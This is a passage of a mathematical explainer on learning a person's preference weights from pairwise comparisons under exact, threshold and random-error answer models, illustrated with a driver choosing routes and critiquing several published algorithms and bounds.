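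The counts also assume that answers are exact, however close the options are. By the seventh bisection of a weight, the two utilities differ by at most 1/128, whatever the weight is. A threshold that happens to fall close to the weight can produce a near tie much earlier, as in the third question. A driver who needs the utilities to differ by more than 0.05 could reliably answer only five of the fourteen questions as posed. In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, bisection lost more accuracy than the other methods as answers became less reliable.

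The learner cannot avoid all close comparisons by choosing different questions. When scores run from 0 to 1, the difference x − y has length at most √k, so moving the weights by ε changes the utility gap between two options by at most ε√k. If every pair the driver sees has a larger gap than that, all weights within ε of w* produce the same answers, and the learner cannot tell them apart. To learn three weights to within 0.01, the learner therefore needs the driver to judge correctly at least one pair of routes whose utilities differ by no more than 0.017.

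## What happens when the two options are too close to tell apart?

Learning precise weights requires close comparisons, which a real driver finds hardest. In the threshold model of Shao and colleagues, the driver states a preference only if the two utilities differ by more than τ, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". The learner does not know τ in advance. A stated preference carries slightly more information than in the exact model, because it means the gap exceeds τ, not just zero.

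### Does the person notice a near tie?

This model assumes that people know when they can't tell two options apart. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes a weaker assumption, that the answer can go either way when the two values are within the threshold of each other. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2016) lets an opponent pick the most damaging answer in those cases, and *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) keeps this rule when the learner asks questions in batches. Under these assumptions, the learner cannot tell which answers are reliable.

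The transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues gives some support to the weaker assumption. After the learning phase, 26 participants each answered ten random questions, and they pressed "too close to call" for only 12 of the 260. Of the stated preferences, 20% conflicted with the learned weights, but only 6.4% did so by a utility gap of more than 0.1. Most conflicts involved pairs with nearly equal utilities under those weights, where people who recognized that they couldn't tell the options apart would have pressed the button more often. Some conflicts must come from errors in the learned weights, so these figures don't measure human error alone.

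The idea of a threshold comes from nineteenth-century psychology. According to the Weber–Fechner law, people can reliably tell which of two physical stimuli is stronger only if they differ by more than a certain proportion, called the just noticeable difference. A fixed proportion becomes a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale, so Ajtai and colleagues can assume a constant threshold without losing generality when the task is to rank items. Learning weights does not allow that change of scale, because the utilities must remain weighted sums of the scores, so a constant τ is a real assumption about people. If the threshold were proportional instead, a driver who could just notice a difference of 0.15 between plans worth about 5 could just notice a difference of 0.036 between plans worth about 1.2.

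### Measuring every option against a benchmark

In Shao and colleagues' work, the options are policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. At each of H steps, a policy earns between 0 and 1 on each objective, and its score on that objective is the expected total. Suppose a navigation program plans a driver's next ten trips together, so H is 10 and each objective can score up to 10. Its three plans have scores for time, safety and scenery, in that order, of A = (10, 0, 0), B = (0, 8, 0) and C = (0, 0, 6). The driver's weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the plans have utilities of 5, 2.4 and 1.2. The value of τ is 0.15.

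The learner first looks for a benchmark that the driver values highly. It takes the highest-scoring option on each objective and compares these k candidates one after another. It switches to a new candidate only if the driver prefers it, and keeps the old one if the driver cannot tell them apart. After k − 1 questions, the benchmark's utility is within τ of the best candidate's. The best candidate has at least 1/k of the utility of the best option overall, because that option's utility is a sum of k parts and each part is at most the utility of the candidate for that objective. So if τ is at most 1/(2k) of the best option's utility, the benchmark has at least 1/(2k) of that utility. In the example, A beats both B and C and becomes the benchmark.

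A valuable benchmark matters because the threshold limits how precisely the learner can measure anything against that benchmark. The true ratio of B's value to A's is 0.48. With A as the benchmark, the learner's estimate of this ratio can fall anywhere from 0.45 to 0.51. If C were the benchmark, the learner would have to calculate the ratio from two separate measurements against C, and the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.37 to 0.62.

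Next, the learner adds options until their score vectors span all the directions in which options vary. Each time, it considers directions at right angles to the vectors it already has and adds the option with the largest component along any of them. In the example, it adds B and then C. This step uses only the known scores, so it requires no questions. The resulting set depends on the person only through the benchmark, so the learner can prepare one set for each of the k possible benchmarks and reuse these sets for everyone.

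Using only the best option for each objective can fail, as Shao and colleagues show with four options that score A (8, 4, 2), B (1, 2, 3), C (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) and D (1, 3, 2), where C's scores are rounded. A is best on the first objective, C on the second and B on the third. But C's vector is 5/6 of A's plus 5/12 of B's, so the driver's valuation of C follows from those of A and B. The learner therefore needs D, although it is not the best on any objective.

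### Five questions for three weights

Comparing A with B shows only that A is better. To find out by how much, the learner offers a mixture that gives A with probability t and otherwise an option that scores zero on every objective, such as not travelling. The mixture has a utility of 5t. The learner adjusts t by bisection until the driver can't tell whether the mixture or B is better, and does the same for C.

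| Question | Utilities | Answer | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 5 and 2.4 | A | A stays the benchmark |
| A or C? | 5 and 1.2 | A | A stays the benchmark |
| A with probability 0.5, or B? | 2.5 and 2.4 | Indistinguishable | B is worth about 0.5 of A |
| A with probability 0.5, or C? | 2.5 and 1.2 | Diluted A | C is worth less than 0.5 of A |
| A with probability 0.25, or C? | 1.25 and 1.2 | Indistinguishable | C is worth about 0.25 of A |

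The true ratios are 0.48 and 0.24. The learner treats its estimates as exact and solves

w·A = 1, w·(0.5A − B) = 0, w·(0.25A − C) = 0.

The three equations are 10w₁ = 1, 5w₁ = 8w₂ and 2.5w₁ = 6w₃, and the first only sets the scale. Solving them gives weights of 0.1, 0.0625 and 0.0417, which become (0.490, 0.306, 0.204) when scaled to add up to 1. The weight error is 0.013, though other stopping points could have raised it to as much as 0.032. The estimated weights still rank A first, so the decision loss is zero.

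Searching for t between 0 and 1 is enough here because the driver prefers A to both other plans. In general, an option the learner adds later may be worth up to 2k times as much as the benchmark. If it is worth more than the benchmark, the learner dilutes that option instead. The published procedure therefore searches ratios from 0 to 4k, starting at 2k. It would take 17 questions in this example, because the first few in each search only confirm that A is better.

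### What the theorems guarantee

Shao and colleagues prove that the procedure needs on the order of k log(k/τ) comparisons, and that its decision loss is at most of order

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) · τ^(1/3),

where d is the intrinsic dimension of the options. (The last line of their proof has 16/3 in place of 14/3.) A second version ignores directions in which the options barely differ, and its loss is at most of order k^(13/6) · τ^(1/3). For three objectives that vary independently, the factor in front of the cube root falls from about 2,200 to 11. For ten, it falls from about 1.2 billion to 147.

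The learner can choose the accuracy ε in the exact case, but cannot choose the threshold τ. The bound is smaller for a more discerning person, but τ has to shrink a thousandfold for the bound to shrink tenfold.

The bound is also too loose to be useful in practice. The proof bounds the loss in terms of the threshold, with both measured as shares of the best option's utility. In the example, the threshold is 3%. With the unstated constants set to 1, the second version's bound on the loss is then more than three times the best utility, so it excludes no possible loss. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the best utility with three objectives, the driver would have to notice differences of less than a millionth of that utility. The constants also include the maximum length of a score vector, which grows with √k. Accounting for that growth would raise the exponent of k from 13/6 to 17/6.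 The theorems do establish that the number of questions stays small and that the loss approaches zero as the threshold does.

### Where the cube root comes from

Some options the learner adds may have only a small component in their new direction. The proof separates weak directions from strong ones at a cutoff c, and the cube root comes from balancing two errors that depend on c.

The first error comes from ignoring the weak directions. No option has a component of more than √k·c in any of them, so this changes utilities by an amount of order c. The second comes from using the strong ones. A small mistake in a ratio shifts one row of the linear system along the benchmark's direction. If the rest of the row has a length of only about c, the row tilts by an angle of about τ/c. The rows may also be nearly parallel to each other, at angles of about c, which can magnify the tilt by another factor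 of 1/c. The total is then of order

c + τ/c².

Suppose τ is 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.1, both terms are 0.1. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01 raises the second term to 10, while raising it to 0.5 makes the first term 0.5. The best cutoff and the resulting error are always of order τ^(1/3).

If the options vary strongly in every direction, no direction has to be ignored. The cutoff can then stay fixed as τ shrinks, and the error is proportional to τ. The cube root appears in the general guarantee because that guarantee also covers sets of options that vary little in some directions.

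The factor in the first theorem is much larger because that version keeps the weak directions. The error in each weak direction can include √k times the sum of the errors in the weak directions before it, so the total can grow by a factor of up to √k + 1 with each one. The second version avoids this by using only the equations from strong directions and choosing the shortest weight vector that satisfies them.

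### Wrong weights that do little harm

Shao and colleagues suspect that the cube root is too pessimistic, and give an example with the options (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, η, −η), where η is small. The first is the benchmark, and the third is almost parallel to it. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.5, 0.5), both η and τ are 0.01, and the learner overestimates both ratios by 0.01. The equations for the last two weights are then

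w₂ + w₃ = 1.01, η(w₂ − w₃) = 0.01.

Dividing the second equation by η turns an error of 0.01 into a difference of 1 between the two weights. The solution is w₂ = 1.005 and w₃ = 0.005, so the learner gives the third objective almost no weight, even though it matters as much as the second.

The driver would barely notice this mistake. The learner picked the third option because no available option had a larger component in its direction, so the second and third scores of any option differ by at most 2η. The large error in w₂ − w₃ is multiplied by that small difference, so the estimated utility of every available option is within (1 + √2)τ, or about 0.024, of its true utility.

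In this example the loss is therefore proportional to τ, even though the weight error is large. The paper leaves open whether this holds in general. Its proof bounds the errors in the weights for the strong directions and then converts them to errors in utility. According to the paper, bounding the utility error directly might remove the cube root.

### Finding the threshold, and getting past it

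The version of the algorithm that drops weak directions needs to know τ to set the cutoff. Shao and colleagues propose to find it by having the driver choose between the benchmark A and a mixture that gives A with probability 1 − η. The learner reduces η until the driver can't tell the two apart. The gap in utility is 5η. If η starts at 1/2 and is halved each time, the driver notices the gap down to 1/32 but not at 1/64. From these six answers, the learner can tell that τ is between 1.6% and 3.1% of A's utility (the true figure is 3%).

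A real driver may find this question easier than the ones the threshold is meant to describe. Anyone can see that a guaranteed trip is better than a 97% chance of the same trip, even if the difference hardly matters to them. The estimate of τ could then be too small for comparisons between different kinds of plan.

Under the model as defined, the threshold need not limit accuracy. Shao and colleagues write that the exact weights "cannot be recovered", but their search stops at the first "indistinguishable". The learner could instead continue until it finds both ends of the indistinguishable range, then take the midpoint. The driver prefers diluted A to B when 5t − 2.4 is above 0.15, which means t is above 0.51, and prefers B when t is below 0.45. The midpoint is 0.48, the true ratio. For C, the ends are 0.21 and 0.27, and the midpoint is 0.24. In the example, 22 more questions would determine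 both ratios to within 0.004, compared with 0.03 for the original search. The number of extra questions grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, so the decision loss can be made arbitrarily small.

This works only if the threshold is perfectly sharp and the same in both directions. People probably don't have such a threshold, given how often they reverse even strong preferences when asked again. The cube root therefore matters most when answers inside the margin are unreliable.

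### When close answers are arbitrary

Bisection still works fairly well when answers inside the margin are arbitrary. Suppose the driver compares B with a 0.5 chance of A and wrongly picks B. The learner now searches between 0.5 and 1, although the true ratio is 0.48. The driver then correctly prefers diluted A at t = 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.531 and 0.516, so the range shrinks towards 0.5 and its midpoint is now 0.508. A wrong answer is possible only when t is within 0.03 of the true ratio, and later correct answers bring the search back towards that value of t. The final error is therefore at most 0.03 plus half the width of the remaining range. However, the learner no longer gets a signal to stop, so it needs a separate rule for when the range is narrow enough.

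Choosing the benchmark is harder because small errors can add up. If the driver can answer arbitrarily when two options are too close to tell apart, they might reject a candidate worth 5.3 for one worth 5.15, and then reject that for one worth 5. With k candidates, the benchmark can end up (k − 1)τ below the best. Acharya and colleagues show that on long lists this gap can exceed any fixed multiple of the threshold τ, even if the learner takes the options in random order.

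Ajtai and colleagues prove that comparing every pair and keeping the option with the most wins limits the loss to 2τ. With six candidates, this takes 15 questions, compared with 5 for the simpler method. No deterministic method can guarantee a smaller loss from these comparisons alone, because three options worth 0, τ and 2τ can beat each other in a cycle, so the comparisons can't distinguish them. For a few objectives, the simpler method is good enough as long as τ is small, and the cube-root bound still holds with larger constants.

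No method can reduce the loss below the order of τ under these conditions. Suppose two drivers have weights (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the threshold τ is 0.1, and the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any two mixtures of these options and the zero option differ by a vector (s, r), with both numbers between −1 and 1. The two drivers' utility gaps then differ by 0.1(s − r), which is at most 0.2. If one driver's gap is above 0.1, the other's is above −0.1, so the second driver may give the same answer as the first. The drivers can therefore answer every question identically, leaving the program unable to tell them apart. Whichever option it picks, one driver loses 0.1, and even with an equal mixture each driver loses 0.05.

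The best possible guarantee thus lies somewhere between τ and its cube root, and later work does not appear to have closed the gap. A result by Zilberstein and colleagues comes close. They adapt a method from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* that sorts a sample of options and uses the order to rule out others without further questions. Suppose the person ranks a above b and b above c, and that

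y − x = 3(a − b) + 2(b − c).

With exact answers, y must be at least as good as x, so the learner can discard x. If each of the two rankings may be wrong by τ, x could be better than y by as much as 5τ. Zilberstein and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers, here 3 + 2, at a number B, so a discarded option can be better than the one the learner keeps by at most Bτ, plus a small tolerance.

This loss is proportional to τ, but the result does not replace the cube root because it covers only one round of elimination, and the learner's favourite option may get slightly worse from one round to the next. A low B also prevents the learner from discarding some options, and the paper gives no limit on the number of questions for the capped version.

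In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, a simulated person with six objectives added a random error of up to δ to each utility gap, so answers could be wrong only when the true gap was within δ. Their method, which combines cuts through the centre of the weight space with this kind of elimination, had 30% less error than the bisection method of Ge and colleagues. When δ was 0.1, its weight error still reached about 0.35 for weights scaled to length 1, or an angle of about 20 degrees between the estimated and true weights.

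### Showing a policy to a person

The algorithm asks people to compare policies, but a driver can't judge a table that lists an action for every possible traffic situation. Comparing one sample trip from each policy isn't enough either. One policy may produce good and bad trips at random while another always produces mediocre ones, so the result would depend on luck.

Shao and colleagues instead describe each policy by at most k + 1 trajectories (complete courses of events), each with a probability. They choose the probabilities so that the trajectories' average scores, weighted by these probabilities, exactly equal the policy's expected scores. In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes with probability 90% and 3 hours with probability 10%, while the subway always takes an hour.

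Such a short list always exists because of Carathéodory's theorem, which states that any weighted average of vectors with k components is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. To shorten a longer list, the learner takes k + 2 trajectories and finds changes to their probabilities that add up to zero and leave every average score the same, which is always possible with that many trajectories. The learner scales these changes so that one probability reaches zero and none becomes negative, removes that trajectory, and repeats until at most k + 1 remain.

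The number of trajectories may grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the full list can be far too long to write down. The algorithm therefore starts with one-step trajectories, extends each by every possible next state, cuts the list back to k + 1, and repeats this until the trajectories are complete.

A random sample of trajectories would be easier to produce, but might omit rare events. If crashes are rare enough, a sample will probably contain none, and a driver who cares only about safety would see no difference between a safe policy and a dangerous one.

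The short list preserves the expected scores but not the spread of outcomes. The drive in the illustration takes 54 minutes on average, so under the linear model, someone who cares only about travel time should prefer it to the subway. But someone with a flight to catch might reasonably choose the subway. With six objectives, a question can also involve up to 14 trajectories. The transplant study avoided this by showing only the six averages for each policy, which is easier to read but leaves out the variation between cases.

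### When does dilution make sense?

Dilution requires an option that scores zero on every objective, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that finding one takes knowledge of the field. They suggest staying put for a navigation program, refusing to play in chess, and giving no answer for a chatbot. These options don't always score zero. A driver who stays at home has no accidents, so if the safety score measures the absence of accidents, staying put gets the highest possible score.

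A reference option z with other scores can still work, provided the learner knows them. Mixing A with z and comparing the result with B gives a utility gap of

t·w*·(A − z) − w*·(B − z),

so the learner can subtract z's scores from everything and proceed as before. But if z is better than A on some objective, A − z has a negative component, and the argument that the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the best option no longer applies.

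The person must also value a 50% chance of A at exactly half of A. People who dislike gambles will value it at less than that. Since the learner usually dilutes the benchmark, these people will seem to value the other options more than they do, and the learner will give too little weight to the benchmark's strong points. In the example, the driver would appear to care less about time than they do.

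Gambles are unnecessary when the learner can scale an option down directly, for instance by showing an invented transplant policy with all its scores halved. Shao and colleagues also suggest diluting coffee with water to learn which beans a person likes. Water lowers the scores for body and aroma together, but someone who hates weak coffee may value a half-strength cup at far less than half the value of a full-strength one. The learner may have no way to scale down options from a fixed list, such as flats or job applicants. Gambles may not help there either, because few employers would give a meaningful answer about a coin toss between hiring someone and leaving the post empty.

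## How many answers are needed when people err at random?

When answers to close comparisons are arbitrary, asking again does not help, and the loss cannot fall below the order of τ. Random errors remove that limit. If the driver picks the better route even slightly more than half the time, asking enough times will make the majority answer right, however close the two routes are, but this can take many answers.

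The driver prefers x to y with probability F(w*·(x − y)/σ), where F(u) is 1/(1 + e^(−u)) in the logistic model and the standard normal cumulative distribution function in Thurstone's. Both functions satisfy F(u) + F(−u) = 1. In Thurstone's model, people perceive each option's utility with a normally distributed error and choose whichever option seems better at that moment.

### The price of a near tie

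Suppose the program asks the same question n times and goes with the majority. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority to

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

This falls to 5% when n is about 1.5/(p − ½)². The last column of the table gives this n for the logistic curve. The normal curve has the same slope at zero as the logistic curve, so the two differ only for clear preferences.

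| Utility gap divided by σ | Right answers, logistic | Right answers, normal | Repetitions for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.0% | 8 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 69.0% | 69.2% | 42 |
| 0.4 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 154 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 2,401 |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of answers needed. By the exact binomial formula, 11 answers are enough for a gap of σ, and about 1,080 for a gap of a tenth of σ. With either method, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

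With σ at 0.1, the earlier fourteen-question search for weights of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11 would therefore need about 78,000 answers in total to get each question right with 95% probability. The question with the widest gap needs 9 answers, and the one with the narrowest gap needs about 30,000. The four questions with gaps of 0.005 or less account for 93% of the total. Much of this effort would be wasted, because the search aims to locate each weight only to within 1/128, and a wrong answer about a threshold 0.003 away from the weight does little harm.

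### Repeating each bisection question

The second algorithm of Ge and colleagues uses this tolerance. It asks each bisection question T times and makes the cut if the majority's share exceeds ½ by more than (p₀ − ½)/2, where p₀ is the chance of a right answer when the gap is ε/√(k − 1). Otherwise it treats w* as close enough to the plane and moves on to the next axis. With three objectives, ε at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, p₀ is 51.8%, so any split between 49.1% and 50.9% counts as a tie.

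The theorem puts the number of answers at the order of log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)². That covers the repetitions of one question, not the whole search. The proof multiplies T by the number of bisection questions, M, but the factor is missing from its last line. All M majorities also have to be reliable at once, which turns log(1/δ) into roughly log(M/δ). In the example, M is 14 and T is about 72,000, so the search takes about a million answers. For the logistic curve, p₀ − ½ is close to ε/(4σ√(k − 1)), and the full count is of order

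(σ²k²/ε²) · log(√k/ε) · log(M/δ).

The gaps aren't known in advance, so the algorithm repeats easy questions as often as hard ones. Ceasing to repeat a question once the majority is clear would save many answers.

The repeated answers also have to be independent. A driver who remembers the previous answer may give it again even if it was wrong. The program could disguise the question by adding the same scores to both routes, which leaves the cut unchanged. Or it could ask many people, provided they have the same weights.

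### Why accuracy becomes so expensive

With exact answers, halving the error takes one more question per weight. With random errors, a remaining range of width r typically leads to a question with a gap of order r, which needs on the order of σ²/r² answers. Each halving therefore costs four times as much as the one before, and the total for one weight is of order

σ²(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 1/ε²) ≈ (4/3)σ²/ε².

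When people err at random, halving the error in the weights takes four times as many answers, so the last halving uses three quarters of the total. Making the weights ten times as accurate takes about a hundred times as many answers, compared with three or four more per weight when there are no random errors.

Errors alone do not cause this. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes smooth comparisons, such as those in the logistic and normal models, from exact and bounded-error ones. Bounded-error comparisons are right with at least some fixed probability above one half, however close the options are.

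Majority votes correct bounded errors with relatively few answers. If the driver is right at least 70% of the time on every question, asking each of the fourteen questions 71 times makes all the majorities right with 95% probability. That takes 994 answers in total, and weights ten times as accurate would take about 1,700. In the smooth models, the number of answers grows as 1/ε² because people make the most mistakes on the close comparisons that precise weights require.

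The learner cannot avoid this growth by asking better questions. Whatever threshold the learner chooses for a question about one weight, changing that weight by ε changes the probability of each answer by at most about ε/(4σ). The share of n answers that favour one option fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), so the change is hard to detect until n reaches about 4σ²/ε². With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, one weight requires about 400 answers, compared with seven if the answers were exact.

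Chen and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a proof using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the chances of the answers depend on the unknown numbers. Under the logistic model, one answer carries a total of at most |x − y|²/(4σ²), where |x − y| is the length of the difference in scores. The information from successive answers adds up, even when the learner uses earlier answers to choose the next question. If n answers supply a total of I, spread over k − 1 independent directions, the average squared weight error in the worst case is at least about (k − 1)²/I. The minimum number of answers is therefore of order

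σ²k²/(|x − y|²ε²).

The main results of Chen and colleagues have even higher powers, 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε³ depending on how smooth the utility is, because Chen and colleagues do not assume that the utility is linear. They estimate the slope of an unknown curved function at one point. To keep the curvature from distorting the estimate, the learner has to compare points close to that one, so almost every comparison is a near tie. A weighted sum has the same slope everywhere, so the learner can compare options that are far apart.

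Smooth errors do have an advantage when the answers come from different people. Suppose a small change to a route gives one passenger 3 units of utility and takes 1 unit from another. With exact answers, each passenger casts one vote, and the votes would be the same if the first gained 1 and the second lost 3, so we can't tell from the votes whether total utility rises or falls. With smooth errors, the passenger with more at stake answers more consistently, so for small changes the average answer favors the option with higher total utility. This requires everyone's σ to be the same, or at least to have the same slope at zero.

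### Fitting all the answers at once

A majority vote reduces thousands of answers to a single verdict. Maximum likelihood instead uses every answer, by choosing the weights w that maximise the sum of

log F(±w·(x − y)/σ)

over the answers, with a plus sign if the driver chose x and a minus sign if the driver chose y. In the logistic case, this is ordinary logistic regression on the score differences without a constant term. No question has to appear twice, and clear preferences contribute too.

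Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this estimate converges for linear utilities and logistic errors. Write ŵ for the estimated weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w*)·(xᵢ − yᵢ))² ) ≤ C √( (k + log(1/δ))/n ).

The left side is the typical error in the predicted utility gaps over the pairs the driver compared. The constant C depends on σ and on how large the gaps can be, because very clear preferences fall on the flat part of the curve, where answers provide little information.

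The proof uses the slope and curvature of the average log-likelihood at the true weights w*. Without sampling error, the slope there would be zero, but with n answers it is of order √((k + log(1/δ))/n). The log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction in which the pairs vary, so its maximum cannot be much further from w* than the slope divided by the curvature.

Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other curves, provided that F′(u)² − F″(u)F(u) stays above some positive constant for every u. For the proof, the condition has to hold only for gaps that can occur. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so no gap is larger than 1, and both the logistic and the normal curve satisfy the condition over that range. If it had to hold for every u, even the logistic curve would fail, because the expression equals F³(1 − F), which tends to zero at both ends.

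A small error in the predicted gaps does not guarantee a small weight error. Let λ be the mean squared score difference along the direction in which the compared pairs vary least. The guarantee for the weights is then

|ŵ − w*| ≤ C √( (k + log(1/δ))/(λn) ).

Suppose the driver's routes typically differ by 0.3 in most directions, but their scenery scores are so close to half their safety scores that they differ by only 0.01 in one direction. The error bound in that direction is 30 times as large, and reducing it to match the others takes 900 times as many answers. As in the threshold model, an error in that direction barely changes the predicted gaps. If the pairs do not vary at all in some direction, λ is zero and there is no bound on the error in the weights.

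With well-chosen pairs, fitting needs far fewer answers than repeated bisection. Suppose half of the questions compare a route that scores only on time with a level route, the other half do the same for safety, and each level route nearly ties with the route it is compared with. Then about 10,000 answers bring the weight error below 0.01 with 95% probability, whereas the bisection algorithm uses a million. However, fitting relies on the shape of F, and assuming the wrong shape can distort the weights.

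Ge and colleagues conclude that, under logistic errors, their active method needs far fewer answers than passive learning. Their comparison uses a count that grows as √k/ε for the active method, but the formula in their theorem grows as k/ε² even for a single question. Once this is corrected, both approaches need on the order of 1/ε² answers. The learner still benefits from choosing its own pairs because it can make sure they vary in every direction.

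The learner can also collect comparisons by asking people to rank several options at once. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate still converges if the learner splits each ranking into pairs and fits them as if they were separate comparisons. Fitting each ranking as a whole makes better use of the data when there is a lot of it.

### When no number is enough

When people answer without error, about (k + log 1/δ)/ε examples are enough to learn to predict their answers, whatever the source of the pairs. Ge and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible when people err at random if F is continuous at zero, as it is in both standard models. In their example, the source always supplies the same pair, whose scores are so close that the chance of a right answer exceeds one half by at most e^(−1/ε). They conclude that the number of answers needed grows exponentially with 1/ε.

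The argument proves more than this, because the gap doesn't have to depend on ε and the source can supply pairs that are arbitrarily close. For any fixed number of answers, some pair is too close for the learner to do much better than guess. The number needed is therefore unbounded, and prediction from arbitrary pairs is impossible in general, not just inefficient. The proof should also specify that the pair trades one objective for another, since otherwise the learner knows the answer in advance.

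A wrong prediction does the driver little harm when two routes have nearly equal utility. Suppose one route is better by 0.001 on time and worse by 0.001 on safety, and the driver's weights on these are 0.55 and 0.45. The utility gap is 0.0001. With σ at 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 24 million answers to find the better route, but choosing the wrong one lowers the driver's utility by only 0.0001. Under the theorem, this mistake is a complete failure because the only criterion is whether the prediction is right. The theorem is consistent with the bound of Zhu and colleagues, which guarantees a small error in the predicted gap but not the correct sign.

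Prediction becomes possible again when near ties are rare. The Tsybakov noise condition requires that, for every t up to one half, the share of pairs on which the chance of error is within t of one half is at most

A·t^(α/(1−α)),

with A positive and α between 0 and 1. With logistic errors, a small t corresponds to gaps of up to about 4σt. If gaps near zero are no more common than other small gaps, the share of such pairs is proportional to t, so the condition holds with α at one half.

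Ge and colleagues also require the pairs to be well spread: the scores must vary equally in all directions, with few extreme values and no heavy concentration in any region. An existing algorithm can then predict preferences from a number of answers that grows as a power of k/ε, though the theorem does not give the exact power. Their proof that well-spread pairs satisfy the Tsybakov condition is incomplete, because its bound on the share of near ties does not shrink to zero as the gap between scores does. The conclusion still holds, because the limits on concentration and extreme values make that share shrink almost in proportion to the gap. Real lists of options may not be spread this way, especially if someone has already removed the obviously bad ones.

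### Where to spend the answers

Asking about every pair equally often is wasteful if some pairs are easy and others hard. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) work out how to divide the answers among a given set of pairs when the aim is to predict the preferred option in every pair.

Measure utilities in units of σ, write z for the score difference x − y of a pair, and let λ_z be the share of answers spent on it. The information per answer is then the matrix

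H = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) zzᵀ,

where p_z is the chance that the person prefers x. After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap for a pair is about √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n). The learner can be confident about the sign only when this is well below the true gap, |w*·z|. The difficulty of the whole problem is therefore

ρ* = min over allocations of the largest zᵀH⁻¹z/(w*·z)² among the pairs,

and n has to be at least of order ρ* log(1/δ).

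This measure depends on the person as well as the pairs. Zhao and Jun prove that any method that is reliable for all weights needs at least 8κρ* log(1/(2.4δ)) answers on average. Here κ is F(B)(1 − F(B)) for the logistic curve F, and B is the largest utility gap among the pairs. The factor 8κ is 1.6 when B is 1 but 0.14 when B is 4, so the bound is weaker when some preferences are very clear.

The learner can't compute the best allocation at the start because it depends on the unknown weights, so the algorithm that Zhao and Jun analyse works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose preferred option is already clear, and recalculates the allocation for the rest. At the end it asks the whole set of questions again, because the confidence bound in the proof does not allow earlier answers to influence which questions the final estimate uses.

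The main term in the number of answers is ρ* times logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the minimum. Other terms can be much larger in practice. In the paper's artificial test, with 100 pairs, 15 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the formula for the initial phase alone gives more than five million answers, although the version the authors ran used 75.

They also propose a simpler rule, which is to always ask about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, defined as the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. Suppose the estimated gap is 0.9 for one pair, give or take 0.6, and 0.1 for another, give or take 0.3. A rule based on the margin of error alone would select the first pair, although its gap is already clearly positive. The new rule selects the second, whose gap could still be positive or negative.

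The new rule can save many answers. Zhao and Jun consider k pairs whose answers reveal nothing about one another. The last pair has a small gap g, and the others have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithms, asking about every pair equally often takes on the order of k/g² answers, while the new rule takes k + 1/g². With six pairs and a g of 0.1, the repetition counts in the first table give 14,406 answers when the questions are divided equally and 2,546 when they are concentrated on the last pair. The paper does not prove a similar saving for pairs in general.

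Zhao and Jun tested this rule on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people had chosen between pairs of chatbot replies. A fixed language model converted each reply into a list of numbers, and the learner fitted linear weights to these. Over 50 random splits of the data, the rule predicted the recorded choices more accurately than five alternatives. It also tended to select better replies from sets of eight, as judged by two other models, though some differences were within the margin of error. The dataset has only one recorded choice per pair, so this experiment could not test the value of repeating a question.

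The artificial test included 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all varied in nearly the same way. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its margin of error, whether or not the sign was right, which favours a method designed to reach that point. The round-based method settled more pairs than any alternative after about 10,000 and 20,000 answers. The rule that always asks about the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than the others because most of its questions were about the hard pairs and gave little information about the remaining directions.

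Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, aim only to choose the best option in each situation, such as the best language model for a given request. They ask about each pair in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer the first option, so a pair that divides people evenly gets 2.8 times as many questions as one that divides them 90 to 10. The average utility lost by the final choices falls as 1/√n, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

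Zhao and Jun reject this kind of goal for training language models, because a program that picks the best of three replies may still rank the other two wrongly. But a driver who wants one good route doesn't need a complete ranking. Telling two nearly equal routes apart takes thousands of answers, and that driver would do better to answer other questions instead.

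## What if only the options on a fixed list can be compared?

Bisection works because the learner can construct a pair of options that cuts the weight space anywhere. A fixed list of N options, such as the existing roads a driver can choose from, allows only N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the options' scores determine where each pair cuts. Often no pair cuts near the middle of the remaining weights.

The learner can always find the best of the N options without using any scores by keeping the winner of each comparison, as it did to choose a benchmark. This takes N − 1 comparisons if the answers are exact. The question is how far the known scores can reduce that number.

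With two objectives, the learner drops every route that is not the best for any weights and lines up the rest from slowest to fastest. In this order, the driver's utility rises up to the favourite route and then falls. Comparing two neighbours in the middle therefore shows which half contains the favourite, so finding it among 1,000 remaining routes takes only ten questions. With three or more objectives, the routes no longer form a line.

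### Ranking the whole list

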